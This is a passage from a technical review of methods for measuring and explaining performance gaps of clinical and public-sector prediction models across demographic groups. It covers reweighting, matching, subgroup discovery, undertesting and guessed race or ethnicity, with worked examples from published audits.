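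*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) uses test sets resampled to balance groups and disease prevalence, so that AUROC differences reflect the model and not the prevalence. However, these differences can't be attributed to the model alone if the groups still differ in other ways. AUROC also depends on how severe or easily visible people's disease is, and balancing the number of sick people doesn't remove those differences.

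A stricter approach compares groups only within narrow categories. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* does this within one hospital, one radiograph view and one age band. Its review of earlier work suggests that the view matters, since one researcher reduced a racial difference in underdiagnosis by choosing separate thresholds for different views. However, each extra category leaves fewer patients to compare.

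To match people on many characteristics at once, analysts can use a single number, the propensity score, which is the estimated probability that someone belongs to a group given their other characteristics. Tripathi and colleagues used it to pair women with men, and Black patients with white patients, whose scores were within 0.05 of theirs. They found no match for 2.8% of Black patients and 69% of women. Many operations, such as gynecologic and prostate surgery, are specific to one sex, which may partly explain why so many women had no match.

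Before matching, the models missed more cases of kidney injury among women than among men but raised fewer false alarms for women. Matching greatly changed the differences between the sexes, but not in a consistent direction, and some reversed. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that the recorded characteristics explain only part of the differences in performance. Their comparison by sex covers less than a third of the women and gives a hospital little evidence of whether the model works for patients whose operations men do not have.

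### Weighting groups to a shared mix

Weighting keeps more of the data than matching does. In the next example, two equally large groups have different proportions of simple and complex cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of simple cases | 80% | 40% |
| Share of complex cases | 20% | 60% |
| Error rate for simple cases | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate for complex cases | 30% | 35% |
| Overall error rate | 14% | 25% |

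The 11-point gap arises partly because group B has more complex cases and partly because the model makes more errors on them in that group. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate these causes by comparing both populations on a shared mix of cases. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of people with features x in the two populations, the shared mix is proportional to

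p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

This gives the most weight to kinds of people who are common in both populations. In the example it is 64% simple cases and 36% complex ones, and the error rates on it are 17.2% for group A and 19.0% for group B. The gap then splits into three parts:

- 3.2 points from moving group A from its own mix to the shared one
- 1.8 points from comparing the two groups on the shared mix
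- 6.0 points from moving group B from the shared mix to its own

Only the 1.8 points reflect worse predictions for the same kind of case.

Real records contain too many combinations of features to count this way. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to predict which population a person came from. If the populations are equally large, each person's weight is the estimated probability that they came from the other one. The weight is therefore substantial for someone who could easily belong to either population and close to zero for someone who clearly belongs to their own.

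Cai and colleagues designed the method for models that do worse in a new place. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to a change in how the remaining features relate to employment. Adding education raised the model's accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

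In two other tests, the drop in accuracy came from the mix of people in the training data. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate in the general population, and collecting data from all ages raised this to 73%. When young people were overrepresented but not the only group in the training data, reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. A developer who splits a gap in this way can therefore avoid collecting unnecessary data.

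Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, adapt the idea to groups within one population. They compare each group with everybody, after weighting everybody to resemble the group:

1. Choose a control variable V, which can be the features, the outcome or the model's forecast.
2. Train a model to predict group membership from V.
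3. To assess group a, weight each person in the whole population by their estimated probability of belonging to a.
4. Calculate the weighted average performance, M_a.
5. Subtract it from the group's own performance: T_a = (average in group a) − M_a.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for T_a by resampling the test data.

If T_a is zero, the group performs as expected from its mix of V, and V is said to explain the gap. The weights lie between 0 and 1, so no single person can dominate the result, whereas methods that divide by the probability of group membership can give a few people very large weights.

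In the example, simple cases get a weight of 1/3 and complex cases 3/4 for the comparison with group B. The population's weighted error rate is 24.25% and group B's rate is 25%, so T_B is 0.75 points. Without weights, group B was 5.5 points worse than the population average of 19.5%, so its mix of cases explains most of that difference.

T_B is small compared with the 5-point difference in complex cases because the comparison population includes group B, which accounts for three quarters of those cases. A T value therefore compares a group with a population that includes it, rather than with another group, and it tends to be smaller for groups that make up more of the population. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow because Pfohl and colleagues treat the estimated weights as fixed when they resample.

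### Which variable explains a gap

The right variable to control for depends on how the groups differ. Under label shift, it is the outcome, because people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in each group. If the model doesn't use group membership, their forecasts and losses also have the same distribution in each group.

Under covariate shift, groups have different distributions of features, but people with the same features have the same probability of the outcome whatever their group. They also get the same forecast, so their expected loss is the same. The gap between groups therefore comes from their different distributions of features.

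Both explanations can fail if the model uses group membership, because people with the same features may then get different forecasts. The table summarizes Pfohl and colleagues' theoretical results. In it, the best possible model gives each person their true probability, given the information the model uses.

| How the groups differ | Model | Control variables that explain the gap |
|---|---|---|
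| Covariate shift | Any model that ignores group membership | Features |
| Covariate shift | Best possible model, with or without group membership | Features or forecast |
| Label shift | Any model that ignores group membership | Outcome |
| Label shift | Best possible model that uses group membership | Forecast |
| Same features imply different risks, without label shift | Best possible model that ignores group membership | None of the three |
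| Same features imply different risks, without label shift | Best possible model that uses group membership | Forecast |

None of these conditions guarantees that the raw gap is zero. The results hold for any measure calculated for each person from the forecast and the outcome, including accuracy and the Brier score.

Pfohl and colleagues checked these re-analyses by simulating seven kinds of difference between two groups. For each kind they generated 70,000 people, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. In the covariate shift setting, a single feature averaged −2 in the first group and 0 in the second, but each value implied the same risk in both. Their formula implies that even a perfect model would have a Brier score of about 0.19 in the first group and 0.24 in the second. In the label shift setting, half of one group and a tenth of the other had the outcome.

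The results mostly matched the theory. For models that ignored group membership, controlling for features removed the difference in log loss (another proper scoring rule) under covariate shift and when the groups' features barely overlapped, but in no other setting. Controlling for the outcome removed the difference only under label shift, and only when the model ignored group membership. The shared-mix method of Cai and colleagues gave similar results overall.

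The success with barely overlapping groups is misleading. If the features reveal which group someone belongs to, almost all the weight goes to members of that group. The method then compares the group with itself, so T_a is close to zero however badly the model performs. In a comparison by sex, a feature such as a record of gynecologic surgery would have this effect.

### Income and health insurance in California

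The two real-data tests used California census records from 2013 to 2018. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000, and the other was to predict whether someone aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. Pfohl and colleagues compared six racial and ethnic groups.

| | People, income task | Earned over $50,000 | People, insurance task | Had public insurance |
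|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 151,163 | 44.9% | 104,642 | 28.6% |
| Black | 40,764 | 32.7% | 41,090 | 50.7% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20.0% | 317,534 | 39.3% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37.4% | 20,734 | 32.3% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30.4% | 8,590 | 39.7% |
| White | 412,572 | 50.4% | 236,842 | 29.9% |

For income, differences in features such as occupation, education and working hours explained more of the performance differences. Adding race or ethnicity to the model improved its predictions only slightly, so the data were fairly close to covariate shift. This is consistent with large raw gaps, since predicting each group's own prevalence for all its members would give a Brier score of 0.16 for Hispanic people and 0.25 for white people.

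For insurance, features generally did not explain the differences between groups, and adding race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded features evidently had different chances of being insured, depending on their group. A developer who saw only the raw gaps could not tell whether features explained them, although the two cases call for different responses. In the insurance task, the model lacks information that race or ethnicity partly supplies, so new features might help.

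The "Other" category, which combines American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people, was an exception in the income task. When the model did not include race and ethnicity, people in this category had different outcome rates from other people with the same forecast. Adding race and ethnicity as a feature did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model fitted this group poorly because the group made up less than 1% of the data. They did not use the census's survey weights, so the results may not represent California's population.

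### Faults and injustices that a control variable can hide

The main objection to weighted comparisons, which Pfohl and colleagues raise themselves, is that they can make a bad model look acceptable. Under covariate shift, controlling for features removes the gap for any model that doesn't use group membership, even a very bad one.

Suppose the model in the earlier example has an error rate of 35% for complex cases in both groups. The overall error rates are 15% in group A and 25% in group B, and the mix of cases explains the whole 10-point gap. But if a better model could reduce the error rate on complex cases to 15%, the overall rates would be 11% and 13%. Eight of the ten points would then come from a fault that developers could fix and that mostly harms group B.

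Controlling for the forecast has a similar weakness. It tests only whether people with the same forecast have the same outcome rate in every group, and a crude model can pass that test.

Biased data can make both raw and weighted comparisons misleading. One of the simulations kept 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. If the true risk is 30% for everyone, the risks in the remaining records are 21% and 12%. A model that fits those records perfectly would underestimate the risk in both groups, and by far more in the second, but an audit on the same records would not detect this.

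Controlling for a variable can also make an unjust difference seem justified. If members of one group wait longer for a diagnosis, they may have more advanced disease when they reach the hospital. Controlling for severity might remove the measured gap, even though the difference in severity results from unequal care.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting weighted comparisons alongside the raw group results, and choosing control variables based on knowledge of what causes the outcome and the features. They focus on the best possible models to show that gaps can remain even with unlimited, representative data and a good fit. They say an important task for future work is to separate those gaps from the errors of models trained on limited data. They also assume that accurate prediction for every group serves the fairness goal, but warn against taking this for granted.

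That is a reasonable answer about poorly fitted models, because developers can test the fit separately. But Pfohl and colleagues leave open which differences are acceptable to control for. The weights can't be used to decide this, since they are the same whether biology or a waiting list made a group's disease more advanced.

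## Audits of clinical and public-sector prediction systems

Auditors of real systems tend to report AUROC, calibration and error rates at a threshold instead of gaps in accuracy or Brier score. Many developers publish no group results. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Fewer than 4% of the devices came with information on race or ethnicity, so fewer than 4% could have come with Brier scores for those groups. Fewer than 19% came with results for age groups, and fewer than 1% with information on socioeconomic factors.

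### Emergency admissions in Scotland

SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) is a score from 1 to 99 that estimates a person's percentage chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of the population, and family doctors use it to plan care for people whose health may deteriorate. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) audited version 3, which has been in use since 2012. It compared the scores of 4.29 million people on 1 May 2016 with whether they had an emergency admission or died in the following year.

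They used two error rates that differ from the ones defined earlier. The false omission rate is the share of people below the threshold who had the outcome. The false discovery rate is the share of people at or above the threshold who did not have it. The AUROCs below come from the February 2024 preprint by Thoma and colleagues, and the differences are approximate because they come from its charts.

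| Groups compared | People (thousands) | AUROC | Higher false omission rate | Largest difference in that rate | Higher false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over / 25 and under | 884 / 1,100 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 65 and over | 12 points | 25 and under |
| Men / women | 1,946 / 2,340 | 0.77 / 0.78 | Men | 0.4 points | Similar |
| Most / least deprived fifth | 923 / 803 | 0.77 / 0.77 | Most deprived | 4 points | Least deprived |
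| White / non-white | 2,862 / 933 | 0.71 / 0.70 | White | 5 points | Non-white |
| Urban / rural | 3,571 / 713 | 0.78 / 0.76 | Urban | 1 point | Rural |
| Mainland / island | 4,204 / 80 | 0.77 / 0.78 | Mainland | 0.8 points | Island |

In every comparison except the one by sex, the group with more missed events had fewer false alarms. A well-calibrated score produces this pattern when one group is at higher risk. For example, if everyone below a 10% threshold has a true risk of 2% in one group and 8% in the other, the false omission rates are 2% and 8% even when every score is exactly right. At the highest thresholds, almost everyone scores below the threshold, so the difference in false omission rates nearly equals the difference in prevalence.

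Thoma and colleagues found good calibration in all groups except those defined by ethnicity, where missing data made the results hard to interpret. They concluded that the differences do not indicate a problem with the score, and they advised against equalizing the error rates because this would make the score worse at predicting admissions. That advice is sound, but it does not address the lower AUROC among people aged 25 and under, which means that the score ranks them less well.

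In the preprint, Thoma and colleagues wrote that age, sex and cause of admission largely drive the differences between groups, but their results only partly support this. Adjusting for age, sex and deprivation cut the largest urban–rural difference in missed events from about 1 point to 0.4. However, it doubled the mainland–island difference and barely changed the differences in false alarms. The journal version gives a looser list of causes, including that the health service may hold less data on some groups.

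Among people who scored below 10% and then had an emergency admission or died, accidents, self-harm, assault and medical complications were more common than among all admissions. This excess was large among men, people aged 25 and under, and the most deprived, and much smaller among women. Respiratory illness was less common than expected in most groups, which suggests that the score predicts it fairly well. Health records contain little that could predict a car crash, so part of the difference between groups is noise that a better model would not remove.

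The results by ethnicity are the least reliable. Ethnicity was missing for 32% of people aged 65 and over but only 5% of those aged 25 and under. Public Health Scotland took it partly from COVID-19 vaccination records, which cannot include anyone who died before the vaccines arrived, and death was one of the outcomes. This probably explains why the AUROC was lower in both ethnic groups than in the whole population. The categories may also be wrong, since about a quarter of people with a recorded ethnicity count as non-white, compared with about 7% in Scotland's 2022 census.

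Sampling error is tiny for most of these groups. The standard error of the overall AUROC is 0.0005. (The preprint gives the same standard error for the 80,000 islanders as for the 4.2 million mainlanders, but the islanders' should be about seven times larger.) But the audit did not cover what doctors did with the scores, so it cannot show whether SPARRA made care more or less equal. Its figures may also not apply to version 4, which Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built for nationwide use from the records of about 4.8 million residents. Their paper, *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, reports better calibration and discrimination than in earlier versions.

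### Reoffending in Catalonia and depression in a national registry

The two case studies by Petersen and colleagues show the benefits of a larger sample. The first used records from the Catalan justice department on 4,652 young people who took part in an educational program after a conviction. The model used their age, sex, origin, province, criminal record and type of crime to predict whether they would reoffend within five years, and 34% did. Petersen and colleagues kept a fifth of the records (about 930 people) for testing and compared 41 overlapping groups of at least 100 people, defined by sex, age, area of origin and province.

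The model worked reasonably well overall, with an AUROC above 0.7 and a calibration error below 0.05. The intervals for the small groups were so wide that Petersen and colleagues called reliable statements about fairness nearly impossible.

The second study predicted diagnoses of major depression from demographic information in a national registry covering 2000 to 2018. It used one cohort of about 240,000 people for training and another of about the same size for validation and testing, which left roughly 160,000 people in the test set. The minimum group size was 2,000. The AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 across groups, and calibration was clearly better for some groups than for others.

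An AUROC of 0.70 in a group of 100 people, 34 of whom reoffend, has a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.81. The same AUROC in a group of 2,000, with equal numbers of cases and controls, has an interval of about 0.68 to 0.72. The first interval covers most of the range that Petersen and colleagues found in the registry, so gaps as large as those in the registry could go undetected in the Catalan data.

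The depression forecasts of Petersen and colleagues are not usable as probabilities, despite the study's size, because it sampled equal numbers of people with and without depression. This sampling inflates the forecasts but leaves the AUROC unchanged, as with the balanced training data described earlier. The good calibration (an error below 0.01) therefore holds only for the artificial mix, and any accuracy or Brier gap would too.

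A low AUROC in one group can also affect who gets help. Suppose a health service offers support to people with a forecast above 70%. Forecasts might run from 20% to 80% in a group that the model predicts well, so some people qualify, but only from 40% to 60% in a group that it predicts badly, so nobody qualifies even if depression is equally common. Petersen and colleagues found in the registry data that people in groups with a higher AUROC tended to get more extreme forecasts and to be prioritized sooner.

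Neither study can show why the model works less well for some groups. Petersen and colleagues also warn that all their measures could hide unfairness if the recorded outcomes are biased, which is a serious concern when the outcome is crime.

### Searching for groups that a model serves badly

An auditor who compares men with women may miss a problem that affects, say, older women with pacemakers. Some researchers therefore use an algorithm to find groups where a model performs poorly, but searching can exaggerate gaps. If a model is 80% accurate in each of 100 groups of 50 people, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 66% by chance. A new sample from that group would probably show accuracy of around 80%. Auditors can avoid this error by searching in one dataset and measuring the gap in another.

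Bissoto and colleagues did this with 223,228 chest X-rays from the CheXpertPlus dataset. They trained a neural network on 80% of the images to detect an enlarged heart, searched for groups in another 10% and measured performance in the last 10%. The search worked as follows:

1. Describe each image by a list of numbers from CLIP, a general-purpose model of pictures and captions that has no medical training.
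2. Add the neural network's own score for an enlarged heart.
3. Sort the images into 15 clusters with similar numbers and scores, without using the true diagnoses.
4. Assign the unused test images to the same clusters and measure performance there.

Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% (90% in the abstract) across the 15 discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups from patient and image records. Prevalence ranged from 8% to 61% in the discovered groups and from 10% to 24% in the others.

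| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22,281 test images | 87% | 47% | 94% | 0.86 |
| Patients up to 60 | 91% | 51% | 95% | 0.88 |
| Patients over 60 | 84% | 45% | 92% | 0.83 |
| White patients | 87% | 43% | 94% | 0.85 |
| Black patients | 83% | 60% | 89% | 0.86 |
| Discovered: high scores | 61% | 98% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Discovered: high scores, many pacemakers | 76% | 77% | 76% | 0.87 |
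| Discovered: men with a high body mass index | 89% | 10% | 95% | 0.77 |

The table's figures imply that roughly 21% of images of Black patients and 14% of images of white patients showed an enlarged heart. In the three-part split of the accuracy gap, higher prevalence lowered accuracy for Black patients by about 3 points, lower specificity reduced it by about 4, and higher sensitivity raised it by about 3. The 4-point accuracy gap therefore does not show the larger gaps in sensitivity and specificity, which a hospital would want to know about.

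The network flagged almost every image in the discovered group with 61% accuracy, so the group's accuracy is essentially the share of flagged images that showed an enlarged heart. That share was about 58% across the whole test set, so the group is probably not a hidden type of patient. The search formed groups using the network's own scores, so it could gather the flagged images together. Grouping this way would make any imperfect classifier appear to have a low-accuracy group, even if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

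Measuring the gap on separate images does not correct this. Bissoto and colleagues argue that prevalence alone cannot explain the differences, because sensitivity and the AUROC also varied, and neither depends on prevalence. But both depend on the scores, so a group of high-scoring images has high sensitivity whoever the patients are, and the AUROC tends to fall when all the scores in a group are similar.

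The network found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in the group of men with a high body mass index, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors should assess such patients themselves. But among all patients with a body mass index above 40, it found 47%, the same share as in the whole test set. A high body mass index alone therefore doesn't explain the missed cases, and a rule based on it might send the wrong patients for review.

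Bissoto and colleagues found that, after a Bonferroni correction, accuracy differed significantly from that of all other images in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and in 8 of the 17 groups from records. AUROC differed significantly only in the group with 61% accuracy. Many groups had something recognizable in common, most often the angle of the X-ray or the presence of tubes and other devices. Others remained unexplained, including two groups that had similar records but differed by 24 points in sensitivity.

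In the best check of the method, Bissoto and colleagues added artificial faults to the data. They put a hospital tag and bright vertical lines on some images, so that both were more common among images with an enlarged heart, and trained a network on the result. The search correctly separated the four combinations of tag and lines, and the measured gaps in accuracy matched the true ones. This shows that the method can find a strong hidden fault, but it is weaker evidence that it can find weak ones, because these faults were made easy to find.

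They also retrained the original network to do better on the group with many pacemakers. Balanced accuracy on patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but the pacemaker labels covered only 200 test images. The gain is about the size of the standard error of either figure, so it is weak evidence that retraining helped. Replacing CLIP with a medical model produced similar gaps but different groups, several of them linked to lung disease. Different searches of this kind may therefore find different useful ways to divide the patients.

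### Unfairness trees

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk*, search patient characteristics directly, so every group is defined by those characteristics. Their "unfairness tree" splits patients in two on the characteristic that best separates those whose risk the model underestimates from those whose risk it overestimates, then tries to split each part again. To choose the characteristic, the method compares each one's distribution among observed events with its distribution among predicted events. If people under 50 account for 20% of the deaths but 30% of the predicted deaths, the difference at that age is 10 percentage points. The method shuffles the data 500 times to estimate how large a difference chance would produce, and stops splitting when no characteristic shows a significantly larger one.

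In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real differences, the tree found a group in 4.8% of runs, close to the intended 5%. With the most severe miscalibration, it found one in 94% of runs. It identified a characteristic responsible for the miscalibration in 92% of the most severe cases but only 6% of the mildest. A tree with no splits is therefore poor evidence that a model works equally well for everyone.

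Neher and Wolfson also tested six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from GUSTO-I, a drug trial of the early 1990s. The models had similar overall AUROCs, from 0.78 to 0.82. But one of the most detailed models underestimated the risk for a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease, and overestimated it for a group of 5,993 American patients. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure separated groups in most of the models. Neher and Wolfson had set aside 20% of the patients, and the patterns were largely the same among them. They still call the original estimates exploratory because no existing correction accounts for the search for groups.

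Neher and Wolfson's method also addresses a problem that affects the audit of SPARRA. If a doctor sees a high score and prevents the predicted admission, the record shows a false alarm. When doctors help one group more than another, the score will seem to overestimate the risk of the group they help more. The method estimates what would have happened without the treatment, but this assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. That assumption is safe in a trial, which assigns drugs at random, but would be much harder to defend in family medicine.

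### Large gaps with little evidence

KAISEN, the auditing tool by Roy and colleagues, shows that a ranking by size can be misleading. The next table gives averages over its 16 simulated prediction tasks. As before, the gap is the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate.

| Characteristic | Average gap | People with the outcome in the smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Tasks with a significant gap |
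|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 0.70 | 3 | 1.02 | Not tested |
| Area deprivation | 0.54 | 7 | 0.67 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The combination of race and insurance has the largest gap, but there is almost no evidence for it. Its smallest detectable gap is 1.02, and two rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the data could not reliably detect any difference. For age, the average gap was only a third of what the audit could detect, so the lack of significant results is weak evidence that there is no gap. The detectable gap is only a rough guide, though, since the gaps for area deprivation were significant in every task despite being smaller than it.

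Roy and colleagues recommend about 8,000 people per group to detect a gap of 0.05 with 80% power, but their own figures don't support this. For groups of 8,000, they list a power of 73% and a smallest detectable gap of 0.016, which cannot both be right.

KAISEN also includes two repairs, which Roy and colleagues tested on 48 simulated datasets. Choosing a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap in error rates every time, by 0.285 on average. Recalibrating the forecasts within each group improved calibration but reduced the gap in only 19 of the 48 datasets, so an auditor can't infer from better calibration that the error rates have become more equal.

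### Outcomes that nobody recorded

More data reduces sampling error, but it does not correct records that are wrong in the same way each time. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) study a common case in which developers take the outcome from a laboratory test and count everyone without a test as healthy. Many sepsis models are built this way. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, more of that group's illness goes unrecorded. Chang and colleagues cite lower rates of colon cancer screening among Black patients and biased heart examinations among women.

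A model trained on records in which one group was tested too little may underestimate that group's risk. If doctors then rely on the model, they test that group even less, and the next set of records is worse.

The same records can make the model look good. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups are ill. Doctors test everyone in group A but only a random half of group B. The model assigns each person the recorded prevalence of their group.

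| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded prevalence and forecast | 20% | 10% |
| Brier score measured on the records | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Brier score measured on the true outcomes | 0.16 | 0.17 |

An audit would find a Brier gap of 0.07 in favor of group B, although the model is slightly worse for group B. A million more patients would only make the wrong answer more precise. In general, if a share m of cases goes unrecorded, regardless of the forecast, and people with a true probability of q get a forecast of p, then

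true expected Brier score − measured expected Brier score = m × q × (1 − 2p)

Unrecorded cases make the measured Brier score too good when their forecasts are below 50%, as most forecasts are for uncommon diseases. For accuracy, an unrecorded case counts as a correct "no" if the model missed it and as a false alarm if the model caught it, so measured accuracy is too high when the model's true sensitivity is below 50% and too low when it is above.

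Chang and colleagues derive results for gaps in the AUROC, judged against the true outcomes, not for gaps in accuracy or the Brier score. If two groups have the same distribution of features and the same risk for given features, undertesting creates no gap, because a model cannot tell the groups apart. If only the distribution of features differs, one group is at higher risk overall. Undertesting the lower-risk group still creates no gap, but undertesting the higher-risk group can create one if it leads to missed cases. The proof for groups with different features assumes that the features determine the outcome perfectly and that doctors mostly test people above a fixed level of risk. Real diseases don't fit these assumptions as neatly, so the result is more useful for identifying dangerous situations than for ruling out gaps in others.

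KAISEN has a diagnostic for deciding whether a gap between groups comes from incorrect outcomes or from the model relying on misleading features. Roy and colleagues found that it was right in all 144 cases when they specified which features might mislead the model. When they specified the wrong features, it missed all 48 cases in which the model's use of misleading features caused the gap, and it gave no warning. Auditors therefore still need to know how hospitals collect the data to use the diagnostic.

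### Group membership that is guessed

Many health records lack race and ethnicity, so auditors estimate them. A common method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with the makeup of their neighborhood to give a probability for each of six groups. The auditor then weights each person by the probability of belonging to the group. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derive the error that this introduces. For an error rate, in large samples it is

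estimated rate − true rate = [ (1 − W) × R × e₁ − W × (1 − R) × e₂ ] / s

R is the overall error rate, W is the group's estimated error rate, and s is the group's true share of the population. Among people the model got wrong, e₁ is the average probability of group membership minus the true share of group members. The term e₂ is the same difference among people it got right.

The estimate of a group's error rate is too high if the guesses count too many group members among the model's errors and too few among its correct predictions. It is too low in the opposite case. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and has an error rate of 30%, compared with 20% overall. Its members are 15% of the people the model got wrong and 8.75% of those it got right. If the guessed probabilities of membership average 12% and 9.5% for these two sets of people, e₁ is −0.03 and e₂ is 0.0075. The auditor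 estimates an error rate of 24% instead of 30%, which removes more than half of the group's excess over the average, because the guesses mix the group with other people, for whom the model works better.

In simulations by Wastvedt and colleagues, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the sampling error but left this bias unchanged. Sampling error was still larger than the bias in most of their scenarios, and they expect the same for very small groups. Surname geocoding is also least reliable for some of those groups. Its AUROC for identifying members is between 0.93 and 0.95 for the four largest US groups, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indian and Alaska Native people.

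The true groups are unknown, so e₁ and e₂ can't be calculated from the audit data. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values and reporting the range of results. They did this for a model that predicts osteoporosis in women on Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, using 100,000 test records. When they assumed that errors in guessing ethnicity were unrelated to errors in predicting osteoporosis, the false positive rates differed somewhat between groups, even with very poor guesses. When they assumed that the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated and the average probabilities were off by 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped.

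Wastvedt and colleagues consider the first assumption more likely, since an unusual surname should have little to do with an unusual medical history. But they defined the outcome as a diagnosis of osteoporosis within six months of a fracture. If doctors test some groups for osteoporosis less often after a fracture, the recorded outcomes are wrong as well, and no range of values for e₁ and e₂ would account for that.
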